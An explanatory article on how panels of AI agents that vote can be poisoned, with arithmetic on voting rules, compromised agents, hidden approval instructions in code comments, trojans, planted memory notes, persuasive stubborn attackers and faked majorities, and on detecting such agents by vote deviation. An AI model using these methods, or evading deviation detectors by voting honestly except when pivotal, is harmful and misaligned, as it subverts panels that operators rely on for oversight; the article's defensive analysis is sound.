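# Poisoned votes in groups of AI agents, and detecting them by how they deviate

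## Voting by groups of AI agents and how it can be poisoned

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes agents from plain language models by their ability to keep track of their state from one exchange to the next, make and carry out plans, and change things outside themselves by using tools or messaging other agents. A panel is a group of agents that judge the same question and settle it by voting. The aggregator is the rule or program that turns their votes into one decision.

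Developers set up panels of agents because a single model's judgment is erratic and pooling several judgments usually helps. But someone who controls a few members, or can persuade the others, may get the decision they want while the vote still looks fair.

Suppose a panel of nine agents reviews proposed changes to a company's software. Each agent votes to approve or reject each change, and votes correctly 80% of the time whether the change is good or bad. Their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't affect how likely another is to make one.

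### Where agents vote

Software review is one area where groups of AI agents already vote. The open-source tool *ai-jury*, available on PyPI (a public library of Python software), has agents from different companies review the same code change, question each other's findings and reach one verdict, either by a panel vote or through a chair agent that writes up the result. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a panel of "validator" agents that review changes to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a firewall or exporting data, before they are made. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel would presumably struggle most.

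In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) used database queries, which make a cleaner test because running a query shows whether it is right. They took the six best query writers among fifteen open models, formed every possible committee of one to six members, and had each committee judge 492 AI-written queries. A query passed only if every member called it correct. Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five passed far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

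Other panels vote on more subjective questions. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three models vote on how to classify comments from academic peer reviews. In GenLayer, a blockchain project, validators running different AI models vote on transactions that call for judgment. Programmers can also use ready-made voting components. Quarkus' *Parallel voting and adaptive model selection* describes the version in LangChain4j, a Java toolkit for building agents, in which three critics score a short story and an aggregator averages the scores.

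Some products consult several models without counting votes. Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to three models and has a fourth merge their answers, according to CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council Aims to Fix the Model Choice Problem*. The fourth model therefore determines the final answer.

### Voting rules

A majority rule requires more than half the votes, while a plurality rule requires only more votes than any other option. If nine agents split 4–3–2 among three options, the first option wins by plurality, but no option wins by majority. On an approve-or-reject question with an odd number of voters, the two rules give the same result. A supermajority rule requires a larger share than a majority rule does, and *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) sets that share at more than 66%. Unanimity requires every vote.

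Voting systems also need a rule for ties. When all three models in *ReviewMap* choose different labels, it uses the label from the first model in a fixed order, so an attacker would do best to target that model. Kaesberg and colleagues instead have their agents talk for another round and vote again.

A weighted vote gives some agents more say than others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the result that, for voters of unequal competence, a weighted majority can be the optimal rule for a two-way choice. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and the agents err independently. A vote from an agent that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds on its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that ratio and picks the side with the larger total. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight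 of 2.20. Five agents that are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each, so the one agent outvotes all five together. He and Yu weight their validators by track record and expertise, adjust for how certain each vote is, and let some specialists veto a change outright. These measures make the panel more accurate as long as the weights are deserved, but they also mean that an attacker gains the most by compromising the agents with the most weight.

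The designer also has to decide whether the agents discuss the question before voting. In a one-shot vote, each agent judges alone, without seeing the others' votes. GenLayer enforces this by having validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them only afterwards. In a vote after discussion, the agents read each other's arguments and may change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority at one moment may not last.

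Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules, holding everything else fixed. Three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model with different expert personas, answered six sets of questions. Under the voting rules the agents chose among several proposed answers, while under the consensus rules they revised one answer until enough of them agreed. Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on reasoning questions, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions. The reasoning figure is an average of gaps of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions. Because these gaps vary so much, voting's advantage may not hold generally, especially since the models were small ones from 2024.

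Agents seem to contribute more to a vote when they think separately first. On StrategyQA, more rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy (with an unexplained jump back up at the tenth round), while more agents slightly raised it. Having every agent draft its own answer before any discussion added 3.3 points. Banning discussion and showing agents only each other's previous answers added 7.4.

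### Condorcet's reason for voting

There is an old mathematical reason to expect that. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a group could be more reliable than any of its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out the conditions of his jury theorem in modern form: an odd number of voters choose between two options, they vote independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, it is

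$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. For the nine-agent panel, the sum runs from five correct votes to nine, and the terms are 6.6%, 17.6%, 30.2%, 30.2% and 13.4%, which add up to 98.0%. One agent alone is right 80% of the time, a panel of three 89.6% and a panel of five 94.2%. The panel of nine therefore gets about one change in fifty wrong, compared with one in five for a single reviewer.

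The same arithmetic shows the price of a stricter rule:

| Approvals needed | Good change passes | Bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 (supermajority) | 91.4% | 0.3% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 13.4% | about 1 in 2 million |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost never lets a bad change through, but it blocks most good ones and gives every member a veto. Requiring six of nine votes seems a reasonable compromise if a bad change would do real damage.

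All of these numbers assume that agents make errors independently, which real agents rarely do. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), for example, three classifiers running on the same underlying model labelled speakers at city council meetings. They were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 94.3% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best classifier.

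Groups of AI voters can also make the same mistake together. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) covers a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which nine AI adjudicators decided whether conference papers deserved acceptance. After reading reviews written by other AI systems, all nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of the papers. Nine independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong about once in two million votes. Conferences can make mistakes, so the adjudicators may have been right about some of these papers. But the figure fell to 5.8% when they read human reviews instead, which suggests that the shared AI reviews caused much of the unanimous disagreement with the conference. A common origin has a similar effect. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models of the same pre-training lineage agreed on errors more often than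 chance predicts.

### Compromised agents and poisoned votes

Condorcet's voters make mistakes, but they all try to get the answer right. A compromised agent is a panel member that serves an attacker's goal, whatever the cause. The technical literature calls such members Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language-model agents that malfunction or act adversarially. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), the attacker takes part as a legitimate member and sees what its neighbours decide, but it cannot rewrite the other agents' prompts, memories or outputs.

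An agent can be compromised in several ways. The easiest for an outsider is probably an injected instruction, which is text planted in something the agent has to read. Someone submitting a software change, for example, could hide a line in a code comment that orders reviewers to approve it. The threat model of He and Yu includes this attack, since validators cannot judge a change without reading it. Chu describes a malicious tool server that hides instructions in the descriptions of its tools and looks to the agent like any other server. The model itself can also be compromised. Someone who tampers with its training can leave a trojan, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Training may also have given the model goals that conflict with its operator's, in which case the attacker is the agent itself and no outsider is involved.

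These routes differ in how many agents they reach. An injected instruction reaches every agent that reads the change, and a trojan is present in every agent that runs the affected model, so a single attack can compromise several agents at once.

Consensus poisoning means steering a group's decision by controlling or influencing some of its votes. The attacker can use the compromised agents' own votes, each of which lowers the 98.0%, or have those agents influence the honest ones before the vote. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Burkholz, 2026) found that a single stubborn, persuasive agent can sway a whole group in the second way.

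The term has no settled meaning yet. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different arrangement, in which an orchestrator (the agent that hands out tasks and collects the results) accepts one sub-agent's answer without a quorum (a minimum number of agents that must agree). No vote takes place, so whoever controls that sub-agent controls the outcome.

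Bappy and colleagues looked for this pattern in 147 recorded runs of AI agents on two benchmarks, GAIA (general assistant tasks) and SWE-Bench (repairing software), in which human annotators had marked 836 errors. They found it 110 times, in 78 of the runs (53.1%). These runs went wrong without any attacker, so the 53.1% counts openings for an attack and is no evidence of how often attackers use them. It also overstates the openings. In the paper's example, the orchestrator planned four searches, carried out none of them, and answered from what it claimed to know of the literature, so no sub-agent had a chance to mislead it. Bappy and colleagues also staged deliberate attacks, but in a separate ten-agent pipeline of their own.

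### What one ballot can reveal

Suppose a change to the company's software adds a web address for downloading customer records, and the new code does not check who is asking. Eight agents reject the change and agent 7 approves it. The vote was manipulated if agent 7 obeyed a comment in the code that ordered reviewers to approve. It was an honest error if agent 7 overlooked the missing check. It was honest dissent if agent 7 read further than the others and found that a gateway in front of the service already checks every request, so the change is safe and the other eight are wrong. The log records the same votes in all three cases.

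Honest dissent is any vote against the majority by an agent that is not compromised, so it includes honest errors when most of the panel is right. It is common. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that *n* honest, independent advisers fail to be unanimous with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the nine-agent panel, this is 87%, and on 56% of votes there are at least two agents on each side. A healthy panel of this kind therefore normally splits. A unanimous vote doesn't prove that a panel is healthy either, because the votes look the same whether all the agents are right or all are wrong.

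How much honest agents disagree also depends on the question. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a 2026 benchmark, used two panels of AI judges, neither of which had been tampered with. The first, a panel of three models, checked whether a review had caught a known, planted flaw, and the correlation between judges was 0.90 to 0.93. The second had to decide, without an answer key, whether a criticism of a paper was real or spurious, and the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58.

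A detector therefore has to compare an agent's votes with a reference, which might be the panel's decision, a known right answer or the agent's own past votes. Vote deviation is the difference between the agent's votes and that reference. The detector flags an agent when the agent's deviation passes a threshold. The false alarm rate is the probability that the detector flags an honest agent, and its power is the probability that it flags a compromised one. Lowering the threshold to catch more attackers raises both probabilities.

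The simplest detector flags any agent that votes against the panel's decision. On a panel of nine honest agents, it flags each agent on 19.7% of votes, which is its false alarm rate. If one agent is compromised and always reverses the vote it would honestly have cast, the detector flags that agent on 75.7% of votes (its power). It misses the agent on the rest mostly because reversing an honest mistake produces a correct vote. False alarms accumulate over repeated votes, and after twenty votes on an all-honest panel, any given agent has a 99% chance of having been flagged at least once.

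## Counting the votes an attacker needs

Checking so many false alarms takes a lot of staff time, so a panel's operator should first work out how much harm compromised agents could do without a detector. The calculation needs only the voting rule, the honest agents' accuracy and the number of agents the attacker controls.

### The margin and the error rate

The margin of a two-way vote is the winning side's votes minus the losing side's. Switching one vote moves the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If the nine-agent panel rejects a bad change by 7–2, the margin is five, and an attacker has to switch three votes to get the change approved. A 5–4 decision needs only one switch.

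On average, 7.2 of nine honest agents vote correctly and 1.8 don't, so the right answer leads by 5.4 votes. Replacing an honest agent with one that always votes for the wrong answer cuts that lead by an average of 1.6 votes. The cut is less than two votes because the honest agent would have been wrong a fifth of the time.

The average lead doesn't give the error rate directly. With *m* compromised agents, the 9 − *m* honest ones have to supply all five of the correct votes that a majority requires, so the probability that the panel is right is

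$$P_{\text{right}}(m) = \sum_{k=5}^{9-m} \binom{9-m}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{\,9-m-k}$$

With three compromised agents, for example, at least five of the remaining six must be right. Exactly five are right 39.3% of the time and all six 26.2% of the time, which adds up to 65.5%.

| Compromised agents | Average lead of the right answer | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
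| 1 | 3.8 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| 5 | −2.6 | 0% | 100% |

An attacker who controls a minority of four agents out of nine makes the group choose the wrong answer two times in three, because that answer needs only one mistaken vote from an honest agent to win a majority.

The panel's error rate depends heavily on how accurate the honest agents are. With three compromised agents, the panel is wrong 11.4% of the time if the honest agents are right 90% of the time, and 58.0% of the time if they are right 70% of the time.

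Enlarging the panel helps only if the compromised share stays small. If honest agents are right with probability *p*, the right answer leads on average as long as the compromised share is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). That limit is 37.5% when honest agents are right 80% of the time and 16.7% when they are right 60% of the time. Both are well below one-half, the share at which no aggregator can recover the right answer from the votes alone. Below the limit, a large enough panel is almost always right, but when the share is close to the limit, adding agents improves accuracy slowly. With a third of the agents compromised and the rest right 80% of the time, a panel of nine is wrong 34.5% of the time and a panel of 21 is wrong 30.2%.

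### Pivotal votes

The first compromised agent lowers the panel's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, the second by a further 9.2, the third by 19.7 and the fourth by 32.8. Each lowers it by more than the last because its vote is more likely to be pivotal, meaning that it changes the panel's decision given how the others voted.

In a panel of nine, a vote is pivotal, meaning it decides the outcome, when the other eight split 4–4. If all eight are honest, that happens 4.6% of the time. An honest ninth agent would have voted correctly on 80% of those splits, so compromising it lowers the panel's accuracy by 0.8 × 4.6%, or 3.7 points, which is the drop in the table. The next agent's vote is pivotal 11.5% of the time once one agent is compromised, 24.6% once two are, and 41.0% once three are.

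Most of a lone attacker's wrong votes therefore don't change the result, but they do leave a record. An attacker that could tell when its vote would decide the result could vote honestly the rest of the time.

### Blocs and evenly split votes

Measuring a voter's power by how often its vote is decisive goes back to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, according to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004). Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, was considering how nations should vote in the new United Nations. He assumed that the other voters were "indifferent", each voting yes or no with equal probability. Then a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half by half the probability that its vote is decisive. If the nine agents voted by tossing coins, each would be decisive 27.3% of the time and on the winning side 63.7% of the time.

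Penrose also calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, among indifferent voters, who vote at random. A bloc about as large as the square root of the number of indifferent voters usually wins, so 10 voters acting together can usually decide a vote among 100 indifferent ones, and 100 can do the same among 10,000. Each random vote moves the margin up or down by one, so the margin among *N* indifferent voters averages zero, with a standard deviation of √*N*. A bloc of *b* voters loses only if the others go against it by more than *b*. By the normal approximation, it wins with probability Φ(*b*/√*N*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bloc of √*N* wins 84% of the time, and a bloc of twice that size wins 98% of the time.

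Penrose's figures are easy to misread. Felsenthal and Machover explain that his 1952 book defines a bloc's power as twice the difference between the percentage of decisions it wins and 50%, so a bloc with 70% power wins 85% of decisions.

The advantage comes from voting together, and honest voters can use it too. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman shows that committee members can raise their own voting power by forming a coalition, but this lowers the average power of the whole group. In a simple model, a coalition benefits its members most when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or roughly four in a group of nine.

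Penrose's square-root result holds only when the other voters are close to evenly split. If a hundred honest agents are each right 80% of the time, the right answer leads by 60 votes on average, with a standard deviation of eight. A bloc of ten has almost no chance of overturning that lead, and the attacker would need about 60 agents to win half the time. The result matters for panels because some questions are hard enough to split honest agents almost evenly, and an attacker who writes the software change can make it that hard to judge.

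Suppose the nine agents are still right 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on three quarters of the changes and 50% on the rest. Their errors are no longer independent, because a hard change makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

| Compromised agents | Panel wrong, all changes equally hard | Panel wrong, mixed changes | Panel wrong, hard changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 50.0% |
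| 1 | 5.6% | 16.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 21.3% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 30.8% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 54.9% | 96.9% |

Against an attacker who can't choose the changes, the mixed panel does worse than the original one when few agents are compromised and slightly better when three or four are. An attacker who submits only hard changes wins more than three quarters of the time with two compromised agents. An operator who knows only that the agents are 80% accurate would badly underestimate the attacker's chances. A related result of Penrose's, that a nation's voting power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters, also assumes that voters decide independently. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) examines cases where they don't.

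### Supermajorities and blocked decisions

The stricter rules that block more good changes on an honest panel also make blocking easier for an attacker. If a rule requires *T* approvals from *n* agents, an attacker must control *T* agents to guarantee an approval and *n* − *T* + 1 to guarantee a block. On the nine-agent panel, five agents can guarantee either result under a majority rule. If the rule requires six approvals, four agents can block any change.

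The table below shows what happens short of certainty. The compromised agents approve every bad change and reject every good one.

| Compromised agents | Either error, 5 of 9 needed | Bad change passes, 6 of 9 needed | Good change blocked, 6 of 9 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 26.3% | 100% |

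Whether to require a sixth vote depends on how much harm each kind of error does and what the attacker wants. Suppose two agents are compromised and one change in ten is bad. Per 100 changes, moving from five approvals to six prevents about 1.1 bad approvals and blocks about 25 more good changes, so it helps only if a bad approval does more harm than about 22 blocked good changes. But an attacker who wants to insert a back door has no reason to reject good changes. If the two compromised agents vote honestly on good changes, the stricter rule blocks only about six more of them, and the threshold falls from 22 to about five. For a panel that guards customer records, the sixth vote seems worth requiring, especially if a person can review blocked changes.

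In an experiment with language models, Byzantine agents also did harm mostly by preventing agreement, and rarely got the group to settle on a corrupted value. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which tried to reach agreement within a limited number of rounds alongside one to four Byzantine agents. Groups without attackers also frequently missed the limit, and larger groups did worse. The experiment tried only one attack strategy, so a more skilful attacker might steer the outcome more often.

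Weighting the votes also changes the count. If one of the nine agents has three votes and the others have one each, a majority is six votes out of eleven. If an attacker compromises the agent with three votes, the panel is wrong 20.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% when an attacker compromises one agent on the unweighted panel.

### How a consistent minority wins

The calculations so far assume that the aggregator can tell which votes agree. That is easy when agents answer "approve" or "reject", but harder when they answer in their own words. Suppose a plurality rule counts answers as the same only if their wording matches. If seven honest agents describe the same flaw in seven different ways, each description gets one vote, and two compromised agents with identical wording win with two.

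Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the consistent minority effect and measures it in an attack on an agent's memory. The agent answered employees' questions about a fictional company's policies, using notes stored from earlier conversations. The attacker was a legitimate user who planted one false note, such as a wrong spending limit, alongside ten genuine ones. To limit the damage, the system answered each question five times, each time using five notes drawn at random from the eleven, and took a vote among the answers. The voters were repeated runs of one agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), but the vote-counting problem is the same as for a panel.

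Sharma counted the same answers in two ways. String voting chose the text that appeared most often. Verdict voting used a separate call to the same model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, then chose the most common label. In an example with two malicious answers and three harmless ones, string voting picks the malicious text because only the malicious answers match. Verdict voting groups the three harmless answers together and the attack fails, although the user may get only some version of "I don't know".

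The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios (93.3%) under string voting and in two (13.3%) under verdict voting, with one set of five runs per scenario. Both methods counted the same answers, so the counting method alone accounts for the difference. String voting gave no protection on this measure, because the attack also succeeded in 93.3% of scenarios with no defence.

The 13.3% was too optimistic. When Sharma repeated each scenario 30 times, for 450 trials in total, the attack succeeded against verdict voting 37.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.4% to 42.3%. Two successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%, so the first figure was probably low by chance. Sharma did not repeat string voting at the larger scale, so the fairest comparison is between 93.3% for string voting on 15 trials and 37.8% for verdict voting on 450, which is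 still a large gap.

The binomial formula explains most of this. A run that draws five of eleven notes has a 5/11 (45%) chance of including the false one. At least three of the five runs include it 41.5% of the time. This is the highest attack success rate possible under verdict voting if every affected run gives the malicious answer and the labels are right, and the observed rate of 37.8% is just below it. Under string voting, two matching answers can be enough to win, and at least two runs include the false note 75% of the time.

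By the same formula, a larger pool of notes lowers the risk. With 20 notes, only a quarter of runs include the false one and the limit falls to 10.4%. In 450 trials with this pool, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But with three false notes and ten genuine ones, it succeeded 92.7% of the time, even under verdict voting.

Verdict voting also has drawbacks. The system made ten model calls per question instead of one, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. The labelling step is a new target, since an attacker who can fool it no longer has to win the vote. Its labels matched a stronger model's on 97.6% of 84 answers, but Sharma did not check either set against human judgments. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which answer is malicious, so a real system would have to group answers by meaning. Where the question allows it, having agents choose from a fixed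 list is simpler and avoids the need for this grouping.

### Working out a panel's exposure

An operator can estimate a panel's exposure in four steps:

1. Write down the voting rule, including any weights, vetoes and tie-breaks, and whether agents answer freely or choose from a list. Work out how many votes guarantee an approval and how many guarantee a block.
2. Estimate the expected margin from past questions whose answers are now known. Do this separately for hard questions, because an attacker will prefer those.
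3. Count how many agents a single breach would compromise together. Agents belong in the same group if they share a model, a supplier, a tool server or a store of notes, and the largest group is the number to use.
4. Put that number into the binomial formula and calculate the error rate, separately for bad approvals and blocked decisions if the rule treats them differently.

Suppose the nine agents run on three models, with three agents on each, and decide by simple majority with an expected margin of 5.4 votes. A trojan in one model compromises three agents, which cuts the expected margin to 0.6 votes and raises the error rate from 2.0% to 34.5%. If the operator used nine unrelated models instead, a trojan in one would compromise one agent and the error rate would be 5.6%.

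The number from the third step can grow after the first breach, as one agent passes a malicious prompt to others or a tampered component takes effect across the system. Chu points out that classical fault-tolerance bounds, such as needing 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* faulty ones, assume a fixed and known number of compromised members. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with one or two more agents than the largest group contains.

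The calculation changes slightly for an instruction hidden in a software change, because all nine agents read it but some may not obey it. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of obeying. If the agents obey or resist independently, each one's chance of rejecting a bad change falls from 80% to 72%, and the panel passes the change 7.6% of the time. If all nine run the same model and obey or resist together, the panel passes it 11.8% of the time. At a 25% chance of obeying, the two rates are nearly equal, at 26.7% for independent agents and 26.5% for agents that act together. At 50%, they are 73.3% and 51.0%. Using different models therefore protects against hidden instructions only if each model already resists most of them.

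## How discussion before the vote spreads an attacker's influence

In the calculations so far, a compromised agent controls only its own vote. If the agents talk before they vote, it can also change the votes of honest agents. Samira Abedini, who worked with Burkholz on the study of stubborn agents, explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) that such an attacker keeps arguing for one position through the usual channels.

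### Two models of how opinions spread

Social scientists worked out the mathematics of this long before there were AI agents. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round of discussion the agent moves to a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose messages it reads. When the nine-agent panel judges a bad change, the number can stand for how likely an agent thinks it is that the change should pass, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). If agent *i* gives agent *j* a share *w*ᵢⱼ of its attention, and its shares add up to one, the rule is

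$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

where *b*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion after round *t*. Honest agents that follow this rule usually settle on a compromise. But an attacker that never changes its opinion eventually pulls all of them to its own position, even if they pay it little attention, because they keep giving ground and it gives none.

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor. In their model each agent also keeps some attachment to its first opinion, *s*ᵢ:

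$$b_i(t+1) = (1-\psi)\, s_i + \psi \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here ψ is the agent's openness to others. At ψ = 1 the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and at ψ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else.

Suppose the honest agents all start at 0 and the attacker stays at 1. Each honest agent gives the attacker a quarter of its attention and the other honest agents the rest. The honest agents then always share one opinion, *b*, and it stops changing when

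$$b = \psi\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,b\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{\psi}{4-3\psi}$$

| Openness | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 |

If each agent votes for whichever answer it thinks more likely, the honest agents' votes all flip at 0.5. With an openness of 0.79, the honest agents end at 0.48 and the panel rejects the change 8–1. With an openness of 0.81, they end at 0.52 and the panel approves it 9–0. Real agents differ from one another, so the switch would be more gradual, but the attacker can still gain many votes beyond its own.

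The tipping point depends on how much attention the attacker gets. If each honest agent divides its attention equally among its eight colleagues, the attacker gets an eighth, and the honest agents switch only at a higher openness, 0.89. The tipping point also depends on how sure the honest agents were to begin with, so hard questions favour the attacker, as they do with voting blocs. If the honest agents start at 0.2 instead of 0 and give the attacker a quarter of their attention, an openness of 0.71 is enough.

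In a long discussion, only an anchor protects agents, because changing their opinions slowly just delays the shift. Burkholz uses a fuller version of the model in which agents can also keep some of their current opinion, even after it has drifted. Agents that keep 90% of it each round but have no anchor still end up at 1. In the worked case, they pass the halfway mark in round 28. A limit on the number of rounds would protect these agents.

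### Testing the model on language-model agents

Burkholz's team tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral-3-14B. Groups of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense, and the other half asked which software tool suited a request. The attacker defended a wrong answer chosen at random. After every round, each agent reported how probable it thought each answer was.

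The agents never saw the equations; the team fitted the model to their reported probabilities afterwards. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those probabilities (*R*² of 0.85 to 0.98), depending on the language model and the set of questions. When fitted only to data up to round 7, it predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an *R*² of 0.77 to 0.97. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, though, so a forecast of no further change might have done nearly as well.

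Predicting which networks are most vulnerable is a better test of the model. In a fully connected network, every agent hears every other, while in a star, the agents at the edge hear only the one at the hub. If the attacker is at the hub, the honest agents hear no one else, so in the worked case an openness of 0.5 would put them at 0.5 rather than 0.2. The model therefore predicts that an attacker does most harm at the hub of a star, less in a fully connected network, and least at the edge of a star.

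Groups of six agents showed this pattern. The team took the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when there was no attacker, and measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. This share averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% with the attacker at the edge. A panel whose chair relays everyone's views is a star network with the chair at the hub, so its operator should protect the chair above all.

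The attacker's influence also depends on which language model the agents run on. When the honest agents had medium levels of stubbornness and persuasiveness, the attacker swayed 9% of them if the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B and 49% if they ran on Ministral-3-14B, averaged over the three networks.

Instructing honest agents to argue more persuasively reduced the attacker's influence most consistently, and for several models the best results came from making the agents both persuasive and stubborn. Ministral-3-14B barely improved, possibly because such a small model struggles to stay in character. Going from four agents to eight also generally helped, though less when the attacker was at the hub. Giving less weight to agents that had answered test questions badly generally helped too. However, a stubborn agent also ignores good arguments, such as a colleague's discovery that a gateway already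 protects the customer records.

Groups whose agents are very open to each other's opinions can go wrong without any attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and each distorted opinions in its own way. In groups that followed DeGroot's rule, these distortions could build up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups of the same models ended much closer to where they should have when agents were anchored to their initial opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

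### Attackers that prevent agreement

Some attackers only want to stop the group from deciding. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, four agents running GPT-4o started at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to agree on one number. Three were honest, and their prompts made each one stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The fourth was either an attacker or, in the control games, another neutral agent. One kind of attacker had a prompt telling it to prevent agreement, and the other had learned by trial and error in a simulation built from 1,000 recorded games. Each of the ten possible mixes of honest agents played 50 games under each condition.

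| Honest agents | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten mixes | 95% | 86% | 83% |
| 3 suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| 2 suggestible, 1 neutral | 100% | 78% | 72% |
| 2 stubborn, 1 suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| 1 of each | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| 2 stubborn, 1 neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |

The percentages show how often the honest agents agreed. With 500 games per condition, the fall from 95% is much too large to be chance, but the difference between the two attackers could easily be. The attack did not work on groups with two stubborn agents and a neutral one, where the honest agents agreed more often when an attacker was present. The 82% agreement without an attacker was the lowest of the ten control results and may just reflect an unlucky batch of games. But even if the true rate is nearer 95%, the attackers had almost no effect on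 this mix.

A group of agents can fail to agree even without an attacker, so a failure to agree does not prove that one is present. *Can AI Agents Agree?* reports 600 games with no attacker, in which 4, 8 or 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. They succeeded in 41.6% of the games. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Models stronger than these two may well do better.

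Warning the agents about attackers also did harm. Qwen3-14B groups reached agreement in 75.4% of games when their prompts did not mention malicious agents and in 59.1% when the prompts said there might be some, although there were none. An operator who wants to add such a warning should first measure how much it reduces agreement.

The experiment's stopping rule also made it easier for attackers to stall a group. A game ended once two thirds of all the agents voted to stop. If four of twelve agents are attackers that never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop for the game to end. A panel that takes a simple majority vote after a fixed number of rounds can't be stalled this way, so an attacker would have to change the decision itself.

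### Attackers that create a false majority

Discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer, and an attacker may not need a vote to cause this. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that cut a debating group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, although only the honest agents' votes counted.

Agents tend to conform, so an attacker gains from making its answer look popular. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, compromised one agent in a group of four and had it make its wrong answer look as if several agents supported it. After three rounds of debate, the group's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems fell from 100% to 26.67%. On questions about logical fallacies, it fell from 86.67% to 46.67%. The attack still did substantial damage with only one of six agents compromised, which makes sense if the number of apparent supporters matters more than the number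 of real ones.

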